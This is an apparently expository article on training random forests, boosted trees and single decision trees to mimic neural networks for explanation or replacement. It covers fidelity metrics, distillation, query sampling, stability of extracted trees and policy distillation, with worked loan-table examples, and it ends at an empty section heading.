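# Random forests and boosted trees as surrogates for neural networks

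## What surrogates, tree ensembles and fidelity are

A surrogate model is trained to reproduce the outputs of another model, usually because the original is too hard to understand or takes too much computation to run. A surrogate for a neural network can be a tree ensemble, which averages or adds up the outputs of many decision trees. An analyst runs the network on many inputs, records its outputs, and trains the trees to predict those outputs instead of the true answers. The analyst doesn't need to examine the network's internals. The method suits data in tables, with one row per case and one named column (a feature) per measured quantity, because an ordinary tree tests one column at a time.

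### One small table

This example uses eight invented loan applicants. The features are income and debt, in thousands of dollars, and the "Repaid" column holds the true labels. The last two columns hold the outputs of a neural network and of a small tree that copies it.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Repaid | Network's probability of repayment | Surrogate tree's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
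| A | 62 | 5 | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 55 | 20 | yes | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 52 | 30 | no | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| D | 48 | 8 | yes | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| E | 41 | 25 | no | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| F | 35 | 6 | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| G | 30 | 18 | no | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| H | 22 | 4 | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A neural network turns a row into a prediction through layers of weighted sums. In a simple one, each hidden unit (an intermediate quantity between input and output) multiplies income by one weight and debt by another, adds the two products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden units, adds a constant, and converts the result to a probability. Training repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights and constants to move the probabilities closer to the true labels. With 20 hidden units, even this two-feature network has 81 adjustable numbers.

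A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. The surrogate in the table first tests whether income is above 45 and then, on either side, whether debt is above 15. That gives four end points, or leaves. Each leaf holds the average target value of the training rows that land in it. Applicants F and H both have low income and low debt, so they share a leaf and both get 0.60, halfway between the network's 0.80 and 0.40. The program that grows the tree picks one test at a time by trying every column and threshold and keeping the split that makes the target values on each side most alike.

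The network's weights can't be read the way the tree can. Suppose one hidden unit has a weight of −1.1 on debt. This doesn't establish that debt counts against the applicant, because the output unit may multiply this hidden unit by a negative number, and then more debt pushes the probability up. Or the hidden unit may be at zero for this applicant, and then a little more debt has no effect through that unit. Nineteen other units also contribute. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, explain that the effect of any one unit depends on all the others in its layer, so its role makes little sense in isolation. They add that a deep network can make reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak regularities in the data, and nothing inside it distinguishes the real ones from accidents of the sample.

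The tree's whole computation for applicant H, by contrast, is "income not above 45, debt not above 15, therefore 0.60". The path is short, and each test uses a column that a loan officer would recognise.

A single small tree is coarse, as F and H show. A random forest reduces this coarseness by growing hundreds of trees separately and averaging their predictions. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the rows, in which some rows appear more than once and others not at all, and each split usually considers only a random subset of the features. The trees therefore differ in where they split and in the values of their leaves. For example, a resample without H can give the low-income, low-debt leaf a value of 0.80, and one without F can give it 0.40.

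Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, fitting each one to the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose each tree makes a single test. Every applicant's prediction starts at the overall mean, 0.60. For applicant F, the first tree splits on income and subtracts 0.175, and the second splits on debt and adds 0.15. The prediction is then 0.575, which is 0.225 below the network's 0.80, and later trees can reduce this gap.

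In both kinds of ensemble, a prediction no longer follows a single short path. A forest of 500 trees has 500 paths for every applicant, so an ensemble may copy the network more closely than one tree does but be much harder to read.

### Teacher, student and soft labels

The trained network is called the teacher, and the model trained on its outputs is called the student. Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs, either instead of the true labels or together with them. A surrogate is a student whose purpose is to explain the teacher. For the tree-growing program, little changes except the target column. It produces an ordinary model of loans when the target is "Repaid", and a model of the network when the target is the network's probabilities.

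The teacher's output can be a hard label or a soft label. The hard label is the class it predicts, which for applicant C is "will repay" because 0.60 is above one half. The soft label is the probability itself. Applicants A and C have the same hard label, but their soft labels are 0.95 and 0.60. A student trained only on hard labels isn't given the information that C is a marginal case.

Soft labels carry more information when there are many classes. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW. A good network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but still many times more than it assigns to "carrot". The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers contain much of what the network has learned about which things resemble each other.

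In *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024), as in Hinton and colleagues' paper, "hard targets" are the true labels, not the classes the teacher predicts.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy measures a model against the truth. Fidelity measures a student against its teacher. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, define both as percentages of test cases, meaning cases held back from training. Write $t_i$ for the class that the teacher chooses on case $i$, $s_i$ for the class that the surrogate chooses, and $y_i$ for the true class. Over $n$ cases the agreement rate is

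$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i = t_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two classes are the same and 0 otherwise. Putting $y_i$ in place of $t_i$ gives the surrogate's accuracy. In the loan table (which has no held-back rows, so this is only arithmetic practice) the two models part on applicant H alone, and the agreement rate is 7 out of 8. The network is wrong only about C, so its accuracy is also 7 out of 8. The surrogate is wrong about both C and H, and scores 6.

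When the outputs are numbers or probabilities, the usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the teacher's outputs that the surrogate captures. *When stakes are high* (2020) uses it to score simple surrogates of a boosted ensemble, and the formula is the same when the teacher is a network:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s(x_i) - t(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t(x_i) - \bar{t}\right)^2}$$

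Here $x_i$ is the row of features for case $i$, $s(x_i)$ and $t(x_i)$ are the surrogate's and the teacher's numerical outputs on it, and $\bar{t}$ is the teacher's mean output. The formula does not use the true labels. An $R^2$ of 1 means the surrogate copies the teacher exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting $\bar{t}$. For the loan table the top sum is 0.095 and the bottom sum is 0.525, so $R^2$ is about 0.82, and F and H account for nearly all of the shortfall from 1.

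The two measures can differ widely. For example, a surrogate might output 0.51 whenever the network's output is above one half and 0.49 whenever it is below. It agrees with the network's decision on all eight applicants, but its $R^2$ is about −0.08, slightly worse than the constant. Agreement is enough if the surrogate only needs to reproduce the yes-or-no decision, but copying a ranking or a price requires checking $R^2$.

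Software can call fidelity "accuracy". Describing the code of one explanation library on GitHub, the developer imatiach-msft (2022) notes that it measures how well a surrogate replicates its teacher using "accuracy" for classification and $R^2$ for regression. A reader could mistake this "accuracy" for accuracy against the truth.

A surrogate's accuracy can differ from both its fidelity and the accuracy of the network it copies. Suppose a two-class network is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases, and a surrogate agrees with it on 950. The surrogate's accuracy depends on where the 50 disagreements fall, because with two classes each disagreement either corrects an error by the network or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If all 50 fall among the network's 100 errors, the surrogate is right on 950 cases. If all 50 fall among the 900 cases that the network got right, the surrogate is right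 on 850. **Its accuracy can therefore lie anywhere from 85% to 95%.** If the disagreements were spread evenly over all the cases, 5 would fall on errors and 45 on correct answers, and the surrogate would be right on 860.

In general, if a network has accuracy $a$ and a surrogate disagrees with it on a share $d$ of cases, the surrogate's accuracy lies between $a - d$ and $a + d$. The upper limit is below $a + d$ when $d$ is bigger than the network's error rate, because the surrogate can't correct more mistakes than the network makes. Craven and Shavlik measured everything needed to check this range against real networks. They extracted small trees for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), finding protein-coding regions in DNA, and classifying records of votes in the US Congress. The range column below follows from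 their figures.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's fidelity | Range open to the tree's accuracy | Tree's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 94.1% | 78.6–90.4% | 81.8% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.7% | 76.3–95.1% | 87.6% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 92.4% | 86.5–98.3% | 91.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 95.9% | 88.1–96.3% | 90.8% |

All four trees are less accurate than their networks, so in each task the network was right in most of the cases where the two disagreed. The promoter tree was the only one that matched the true labels more often than it matched its network, and roughly four in ten of its disagreements must have been on examples the network got wrong.

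### Explaining a network and replacing it

People copy networks for two purposes, and what counts as a good copy depends on which purpose they have.

A bank may keep the network in service and use the surrogate to understand what drives its decisions. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish models that people can inspect directly, such as decision trees, from explanations generated after a model is trained. They class surrogates with the explanations, and warn that these can be misleading or unstable. A surrogate used to explain the network should be judged by its fidelity, so it should copy the network's errors too. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, point out that a perfect mimic makes the same mistakes as the original model. The surrogate tree therefore succeeds on Applicant C, although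 the loan went bad. It fails on Applicant H, because it gives a clear two-step reason for approving a loan that the network would refuse.

The other purpose is to replace the network with the copy. Frosst and Hinton did this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a tree whose tests each weigh all the pixels of an image. The network classified 99.21% of test digits correctly. The same kind of tree reached at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76% with the network's help, which closed about half the gap. For this purpose, fidelity matters only as a means to accuracy, so a departure from the network is an improvement when the copy is right.

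How one should train the copy depends on whether it will replace the network or explain it. Hinton and colleagues found that mixing in the true labels with a small weight helps, because a small student usually cannot match its teacher exactly and may as well err towards the correct answer. This is good advice for a replacement, but it seems a poor idea for an explanation, because it makes the surrogate less likely to reproduce the network's mistakes, which someone would want an explanation to show.

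### Where the idea came from

The earliest work in this line aimed to explain neural networks. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, used the trained network to label both the original training cases and new ones that the algorithm generated, and grew a tree of at most 15 internal tests from those labels. Craven and Shavlik wanted a tree that a person could follow, and they argued that the method would work on any opaque model because it needed only the model's answers. On all four tasks, the extracted tree was also more accurate than one that C4.5, a standard tree-growing program, learned directly from the true labels, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On heart disease, the extracted tree reached 81.8% accuracy, against 71.0% for C4.5.

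The second strand aimed to reduce the computation that models need. In 2006 Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression, which ran unlabelled data through a large ensemble of models and trained one small neural network on the resulting scores. The ensemble was the teacher and the network the student, the reverse of the loan example. Ba and Caruana reported that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. In 2015 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the approach further and called it distillation. Their main addition was a "temperature", a number that divides the teacher's raw scores before they become probabilities, so that confident outputs soften and the small differences between unlikely classes have more influence on training. At a temperature of 5, applicant A's 0.95 would become 0.64. On MNIST their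 large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large one's soft labels. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single constant, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

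## Choosing the inputs on which the network is questioned

The surrogate tree for the eight loan applicants outputs 0.25 for anyone with an income of at most 45 and a debt above 15. This value is based only on applicants E and G. The tree therefore outputs 0.25 for someone with an income of 44 and a debt of 90, but nobody ran the network on such a person, so nobody knows how close this is to the network's output. A surrogate contains information about the network only at the query points, the inputs on which an analyst recorded the network's output. For any other input, it outputs the value of the leaf that the input falls into, even if the input is far outside the range of the data.

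True labels are often hard to get. A bank, for example, has to wait years to learn who repaid. The teacher's outputs take very little computation, so an analyst can have as many as a computer can process, and the difficulty is choosing the inputs.

### Sources of query points

The simplest choice is the network's own training set. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) repeats the usual advice to use the training data or other data from the same distribution. But the training set may have only a few hundred rows, and the network's outputs on them may partly reproduce the labels it was trained on.

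Unlabelled data avoids the second problem because it comes from real cases, whose features combine realistically. A bank, for example, may hold thousands of applications whose outcome it never learned. The model-compression work of 2006 relied on data of this kind.

An analyst with too few real rows can estimate how the features are distributed and generate new rows from the estimate. Drawing each column separately is simple, but it can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) stays closer to the data by taking a real row, adding random noise to its numbers, and occasionally switching a category to a neighbouring one. The analyst chooses the amount of noise, and too much can produce impossible combinations again.

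An analyst can generate all these rows before growing the tree, or add them during growth to any branch that has too few.

### Drawing new points inside a branch

The lower tests of an ordinary tree are the least reliable, because every split divides the rows that remain. The heart-disease data that Craven and Shavlik used has 303 patients, and three rounds of even splits leave about 38 in each branch. Their algorithm, TREPAN, tops up the branches with queries:

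1. After labelling the training rows with the network's classes, it uses these rows to estimate the distribution of each feature on its own, by counting categories and by smoothing the observed numbers into a curve.
2. It picks the leaf where further growth could raise fidelity most. The priority of a leaf is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf with 10% of the cases and 50% disagreement (0.05) comes before one with 40% of the cases and 10% disagreement (0.04).
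3. It collects the tests on the path to that leaf, for example "income not above 45, debt not above 15". If fewer than 1,000 training rows pass them, it generates more cases by drawing a random value for every feature within these limits, and runs the network on the results.
4. It finds the best single-feature test on these cases, then tries to extend it to an "m-of-n" test. Such a test might require at least two of three conditions: income above 45, debt not above 15, owns a home.
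5. It draws further cases in each new branch to see whether the branch needs splitting again. A branch becomes a leaf once the algorithm is 95% confident that the network puts at least 95% of its cases in one class.

TREPAN's trees were small, averaging 9 to 12 tests depending on the task, compared with 11 to 155 for trees that C4.5 learned from the true labels. This comparison slightly favors TREPAN, because an m-of-n test contains several conditions. If every condition is counted, TREPAN's trees were larger than C4.5's on three of the four tasks (only slightly on voting) and much smaller on protein coding, with 36 conditions compared with 155.

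In step 3, TREPAN draws each feature independently within the limits of the branch, so it can waste tests describing how the network treats combinations of feature values that never occur.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by describing the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own mean and spread for every feature. If young applicants without mortgages form one cluster and older applicants with mortgages form another, inputs drawn from these clusters roughly preserve the relationship between age and having a mortgage.

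The tests on a path give each feature $i$ a lower limit $s_i$ and an upper limit $t_i$, either of which may be infinite. A branch is therefore a box. To draw a point in it, the algorithm first works out how much of each cluster $j$ lies inside:

$$w_j = c_j \, q_{j1} \, q_{j2} \cdots q_{jd}, \qquad q_{ji} = F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $c_j$ is the cluster's share of the mixture, and $F_{ji}(z)$ is the probability that a value drawn from the cluster's bell curve for feature $i$ falls below $z$. Each $q_{ji}$ is the probability that such a value lands between the branch's limits, $s_i$ and $t_i$. The algorithm picks a cluster with probability proportional to $w_j$. It then draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at those limits, and runs the teacher on the new point. It repeats this a fixed number of times for each split, and splits the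 leaf that offers the largest gain.

Every draw lands in the branch. For their older "born-again" trees, Breiman and Shang (1996) drew points from the whole distribution and discarded those that fell outside the branch, so a branch that holds one case in a thousand would need about a million draws to yield 1,000 points.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of draws grows, their tree approaches the one the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. This does not guarantee that the tree copies the network well on real cases. The unlimited data would come from the fitted clusters, which may describe real cases badly, and a tree of that size may be a poor copy of the network however many points are used to build it.

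They also compared the method with CART, a standard tree-growing program, which they ran on the training rows with the teacher's outputs as targets. The table shows their five tasks that had a neural network as teacher. The $F_1$ score combines the share of the tree's positive predictions that match the network's with the share of the network's positives that the tree also labels positive. Mean squared error applies to numerical outputs.

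| Task | Rows | Measure of fidelity | Model extraction | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | $F_1$ (higher is better) | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | $F_1$ | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | $F_1$ | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | squared error (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Model extraction also won all seven of the other comparisons, which used random forests and control policies as teachers. Twelve wins out of twelve are unlikely to be luck, but most of the gains with network teachers are modest. The datasets are also tiny, and extra points should help most when data is scarce, so a bank with a million real applications would probably gain less.

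### Queries made without the training data

Sometimes the analyst has the network but not the data, for instance because it is confidential. A surrogate fitted without the data can perform badly, as Marton and colleagues show. They trained a network to predict credit-card default from 23 features of 30,000 clients in Taiwan, then acted as if the clients' records were unavailable. They generated 10,000 artificial clients, drawing each feature from a randomly chosen distribution, and fitted a tree to the network's outputs on them.

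The tree's first test was whether a past monthly payment exceeded 373,000. Above that amount it always predicted no default, whatever the client's record of late payments. An analyst would conclude that one large payment settles the matter for the network. In fact only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had made such a payment. Another 29,928 landed together in a single leaf at the far end of the tree, which predicted default. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the artificial clients and 25.3% of the real ones. **An analyst without real data would have seen only the first figure.**

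Marton and colleagues report that querying the network on more than 10,000 points increased the running time but not the fidelity, since the additional points lay in the same wrong regions of the input space.

Their remedy, which they call an I-Net, is a second neural network that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs a decision tree, without querying the first network. To train it, they generated many artificial datasets, trained a small network on each, and adjusted the I-Net until its trees matched those networks on the data they were trained on. For the credit network, the I-Net produced a tree that first tests whether the client's latest payment was at least three months late. The tree's fidelity on real clients was 75.8%.

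That is less impressive than it looks, because a surrogate that always answered "no default" would have scored about 75%. This estimate comes from the bad tree, which predicted default for all but 7 clients, so its score of 25.3% must be close to the share of clients for whom the network predicted default. Marton and colleagues argue that the I-Net's test is sensible because clients who pay late do default more often, but this is evidence about the clients, not the network.

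Over eight datasets, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%, against 73.2% for the best of three ways of drawing random queries. Random queries gave higher fidelity on two of the eight, including heart disease (85.7% against 73.3%). The I-Net also needs the network's weights, so an outside auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't use it.

Marton and colleagues suggest that a more complex surrogate depends less on good queries because it can represent both the regions that matter and those that don't. Soft trees, whose tests weigh all the features at once, averaged 82.8% with uniformly random queries, compared with 72.8% for ordinary trees. A tree ensemble might benefit in the same way, though they didn't test one. But excluding I-Nets, their soft tree for the credit network reached only 38.8% with those queries, so a complex surrogate still needs realistic ones.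 Even a few hundred real rows, labeled or not, would have been enough to reveal the failure.

### Different samples, different trees

Even when the query points are well chosen, replacing one of them can change the tree's first test. The loan tree's first test is "income above 45" because that split removes 0.245 of the 0.525 total squared variation in the network's outputs, while a split at an income of 32 removes 0.240. If applicant H is replaced with a similar person, with an income of 21 and a debt of 5, for whom the network outputs 0.35 instead of 0.40, the split at 32 removes more variation than the split at 45 (0.271 against 0.263) and becomes the first test.

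The new tree splits on income at 32 and then on debt in both branches. Its first split separates F from H, who shared a leaf in the old tree. Both trees have four leaves, and their $R^2$ values on the original eight applicants are 0.82 and 0.85. Two analysts could therefore give a loan officer different accounts of the same network, each with a fairly high fidelity score.

Bastani and colleagues measured how much repeated runs differ. They extracted ten trees from one random forest model of diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. With 2,000 points, the share was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000 points, it rose to 0.67 and 0.25. Born-again trees gained little from ten times the data because few points reached the lower branches.

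Whether chance variation in the tree matters depends on the purpose of the copy. Zhou and colleagues accept that if the tree replaces the teacher network, it correctly explains its own decisions, even if chance shaped it. But a tree meant to explain the teacher has to come out the same when someone repeats the procedure. A forest varies less than a single tree because it averages over many versions of a near-tied split.

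### How many points fix a split

*Approximation Trees* turns this requirement into a test at every split. It scores a split by Gini impurity, the probability that two cases drawn at random from a group belong to different classes. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the gap in impurity between the best split and a rival on $n$ query points, and let $\hat{\sigma}^2/n$ be the estimated variance of that gap. A fresh sample would give a somewhat different gap, and the worry is that its sign might change. The chance of this is below $\alpha$ when

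$$|\hat{\Delta}| > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\sigma}^2}{n}}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.28 when $\alpha$ is 0.1). The 2 is there because both samples are random. If the condition fails, and the present chance of a reversal is $p$, the algorithm raises the number of points to about

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

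For example, if 1,000 points leave a 25% chance of reversal, $Z_p$ is 0.67 and the split needs about 3,600 points. If the gap between the best split and its competitor were half as large, it would need four times as many. With several competing splits, the algorithm adds up their chances of overtaking the best one and requires the total to stay below $\alpha$. The algorithm also caps the number of points, because it would otherwise run forever when splits tie exactly.

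The caps strongly affected whether repeated copies produced the same tree. In a simulation with only five features, Zhou and colleagues copied one random forest 100 times with trees five levels deep. They tried caps of 10,000, 100,000 and a million points per split, and only the million-point cap gave the same tree every time. Agreement with the forest averaged about 95% and hardly changed with the cap, so a fidelity score wouldn't have revealed the difference.

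The method was then applied to an 88-question screening tool for depression, using answers from 836 patients. The resulting tree uses at most five questions per patient and has 90% agreement with the forest. With up to 500,000 points per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree structure.

A later method from the same line of work compares whole trees. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, grow 100 candidate trees, each on its own generated sample, and group those that test the same features in the same positions. They measure the average loss of each group's best tree against the teacher on one common sample. If the leader is ahead of a rival by $d$, and the difference in loss has variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$ from point to point, the sample size has to exceed

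$$n' = \frac{2Z_\alpha^2\hat{\sigma}^2}{d^2}$$

This is the same calculation as before, applied to trees instead of splits. It uses only the candidates and their losses, so it also works for rule lists and formulas.

They ran it 100 times on each of two medical datasets, with trees three levels deep and at most 100,000 points. The table shows how many runs produced the most common structure.

| Dataset | 1,000 points, no test | Approximation trees | Whole-tree method |
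|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic mass | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 11% | 14% | 94% |

The breast-cancer features include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei. These measurements rise and fall together, so many candidate splits score almost equally well, which probably explains why the split-by-split test did poorly on this dataset.

The 100% and 94% call for some caution. Two trees count as the same structure if they test the same features, whatever the thresholds, so the two loan trees count as identical. At a depth of seven, the method added no stability on the breast-cancer data, because too many different trees copied the forest about equally well. Zhou and colleagues also found that drawing the features independently made shallow trees easier to stabilise, but the points that separated the candidates might be combinations that rarely occur, so a perfectly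 reproducible tree could still describe the teacher poorly on realistic inputs.

All these stability experiments used random forests as teachers. Both tests use only the teacher's outputs, so they should also apply to neural networks. But they hold the teacher fixed, and retraining a network on new data, or only from a different random start, might lead to a different tree.

### When the copy controls what happens next

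A control policy picks an action from the current state, and the action affects the next state. A student trained only on states its teacher visited has no guidance once a small error takes it to a new state, where it is likely to make a bigger error. Bastani, Kim and Bastani's shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), gives an example from the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Two trees agreed with the teacher on 86.8% and 83.8% of test states but earned rewards of 190.0 and 35.6, respectively, compared with the teacher's 200.

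The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student acts, the teacher supplies the right action for every state the student reached, and the student trains again on all the data so far (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues fitted about 40,000 small policies, including single trees, and found that DAgger beat training only on states the teacher had reached, both on classic control tasks and on simulated robots (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, 2025).

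*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) shows, for one robot task and a student that isn't a tree, that the gain from labelling the student's states doesn't come merely from having more labels. With 26,373 labels in each case, training on the teacher's states gave 66.7% success and training on the student's gave 87.8%. Increasing the labels on the teacher's states to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%.

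*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (Acero and Li, 2024) used gradient boosting as the student. The teachers were neural networks, each trained for 205 simulated hours, that controlled a simulated four-legged robot in four gaits. During every episode of data collection, teacher and student alternated control, and the teacher's share fell from every step to one step in eight. Ten minutes of simulated movement per gait was enough to train the student. Ordinary DAgger, which lacks this alternation, gave unstable gaits.

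| Gait | $R^2$ of the boosted copy | Reward compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.971 | over 10% higher |
| Trot | 0.986 | 3% higher |
| Pace | 0.975 | 2% higher |
| Bound | 0.954 | nearly 7% higher |

The rewards come from runs in which the boosted trees controlled the robot alone, a situation their training data did not include. Acero and Li attribute the improvement mainly to closer tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate. They measured all of this in simulation and give no figures for boosted trees trained only on states the teacher visited.

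## Training a random forest on a network's outputs

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) set out the version of the method that most later work follows. To build a surrogate, an analyst trains a forest this way with the network's outputs as the target.

### From recorded outputs to a forest

Suppose a bank has 10,000 past applications with 20 features each, and a network that outputs a probability of repayment. A forest of 500 trees copies the network as follows:

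1. Run the network on all 10,000 applications and store its probabilities as the target column. Set 2,000 rows aside for the final check.
2. For each tree, draw 8,000 rows at random from the other 8,000, putting each row back after drawing it.
3. Grow a tree on the drawn rows. At every split, pick a few features at random and search only those for the best test. Breiman tried a single feature, and also the largest whole number below $\log_2 M + 1$ for $M$ features, which is 5 here. On average the two choices changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. He let the trees grow to full size and didn't prune them.
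4. To predict for a new applicant, send the row down all 500 trees and average the values of the leaves it reaches.
5. Run the forest on the 2,000 rows set aside and compute $R^2$ against the network's probabilities.

Step 4 averages numbers, but in the classification forests in Breiman's paper, each tree votes for one class. An analyst who trains on hard labels and reads the share of votes as a probability can get a figure far from the network's. For example, if the network gives 0.60 to every applicant of a certain kind, their hard labels are all "will repay", so every tree votes that way and the share of votes is 100%. A forest trained on the soft labels outputs 0.60.

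The target column can also stop reflecting the network's outputs if it includes true labels. *Cross-Paradigm Knowledge Distillation* (Moghadasi, 2026) reduces the network's probabilities to the most likely class and blends this with the true label before growing the forest. The forests averaged 95.7% accuracy on classification tasks and an $R^2$ of 0.744 on regression tasks. Both figures compare the forests' predictions with the true answers, so they don't measure how closely the forests copied the network.

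*Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) says that a teacher network's soft labels for its own training rows are relatively poor, partly because of overfitting, and uses cross-validation to get better ones. The method splits the training set into five parts, trains a teacher on four, and records its outputs on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The whole process runs five times with different splits, so every row gets five soft labels from teachers that were not trained on it, and their average becomes the target. This is a sensible way to train a replacement for a network, but it is awkward for explaining one, because the labels come from 25 different networks and none of them is the network being explained.

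### Why averaging steadies the copy

A single tree changes when the query points do. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one tree's output for a fixed applicant over many different samples of query points, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outputs of two trees in the same forest. The average of $B$ trees then has variance

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2$$

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. If one tree's output typically varies by 0.10 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the output of a 500-tree forest varies by about 0.063, and a million trees would do no better. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.2 reduces it to 0.045, which is why step 3 restricts the features. If income gives the best first split in almost every resample, almost every tree starts with income and the trees make the same errors. When income is sometimes unavailable, some trees have to start with another feature, though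 each tree is then a little worse on its own.

Breiman put this trade-off into a bound on the forest's error rate:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar{\rho}\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

With two classes, the strength $s$ is twice the average accuracy of a single tree, minus one, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between which cases two trees get right. In a surrogate, "right" means agreeing with the network. If single trees agree with the network on 80% of cases, $s$ is 0.6, and with $\bar{\rho}$ at 0.2 the bound on the forest's disagreement with the network is 36%. Halving the correlation halves the bound to 18%. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, and the errors he measured were often far lower than these bounds. On a set of letter images, single trees misclassified 19.8% and the forest 3.5%. For handwritten zip-code digits the figures were 20.6% and 6.3%, and for a diabetes dataset 33.1%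 and 24.2%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the forest's advantage, because the single trees were grown on resampled rows with restricted features, and a tree built to stand alone would usually do better.

Those experiments used true labels, which contain noise. For example, two people with identical records may differ in whether they have diabetes. A network always gives the same output for the same input, so a forest trained on its outputs has no label noise to average away. Averaging the trees instead reduces the variation that comes from which query points the analyst happened to collect.

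Breiman also proved that the forest's error approaches a limit as the number of trees grows, so extra trees take computing time but don't cause overfitting. A large forest can still copy the network poorly if the network uses a column that the forest doesn't have, or if some region contains no query points, because all the trees then make the same kind of error and averaging doesn't help.

### Outputs the forest cannot reach

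A leaf's value is an average of recorded network outputs, and the forest's output is an average of leaf values, so the forest's output can't be higher than the highest recorded output or lower than the lowest. In the table of eight loan applicants, the network's outputs run from 0.20 for applicant G to 0.95 for applicant A, so no forest trained on those rows can output 0.97 or 0.10.

The forest doesn't reach even these limits. A resample of eight rows leaves out A about 34% of the time. Trees grown on those resamples can output at most 0.85 for A, the next highest value in the table (applicant D's). Even if every other tree gives A its own leaf and outputs 0.95, the average over a large forest is at most 0.92. Forests pull the most extreme outputs towards the middle in this way, but much less when there are many similar rows near the extreme.

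The limit matters more when the network predicts a quantity such as a price. Suppose an analyst trains a forest on a network's prices for flats of up to 150 square metres. For a flat of 300 square metres, the network's price may keep rising, but the forest's stays at about the level of the largest flats it was trained on. The forest's price might be closer to the market price, but the forest isn't a good copy of the network. The analyst can fix this by also training the forest on the network's prices for larger flats, which doesn't require any actual sale prices.

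### Estimating fidelity from the points left out

A fully grown forest matches the network closely on its own training points, because many of its trees have a leaf for each of them. Fidelity therefore has to come from other points. Setting rows aside is one way to get them, and resampling supplies another. The chance that a given row is missing from a resample of $n$ rows is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx 0.37$$

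so in a forest of 500 trees, about 184 never used that row. Averaging only those trees gives an "out-of-bag" output for it. An analyst can do this for every row, put the results into the usual $R^2$ formula against the network's outputs, and get a fidelity estimate without setting anything aside. According to Breiman, earlier experiments had found such estimates as accurate as a test set of the same size as the training set. They lean towards pessimism in a small forest, because each one uses only about a third of the trees, and he advised growing more trees than the test error needs.

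A surrogate's out-of-bag estimate measures fidelity only on inputs like the query points. For the credit-card network in the previous section, an out-of-bag estimate from artificial clients would have been as misleading as the tree's fidelity on them. The estimate can also be too high when the analyst makes the query points by adding noise to real rows. If ten query points are slightly altered copies of one applicant, a tree trained without one of them was probably trained on several of the others. Leaving out all ten together avoids this.

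### Essay scores from 61 text features

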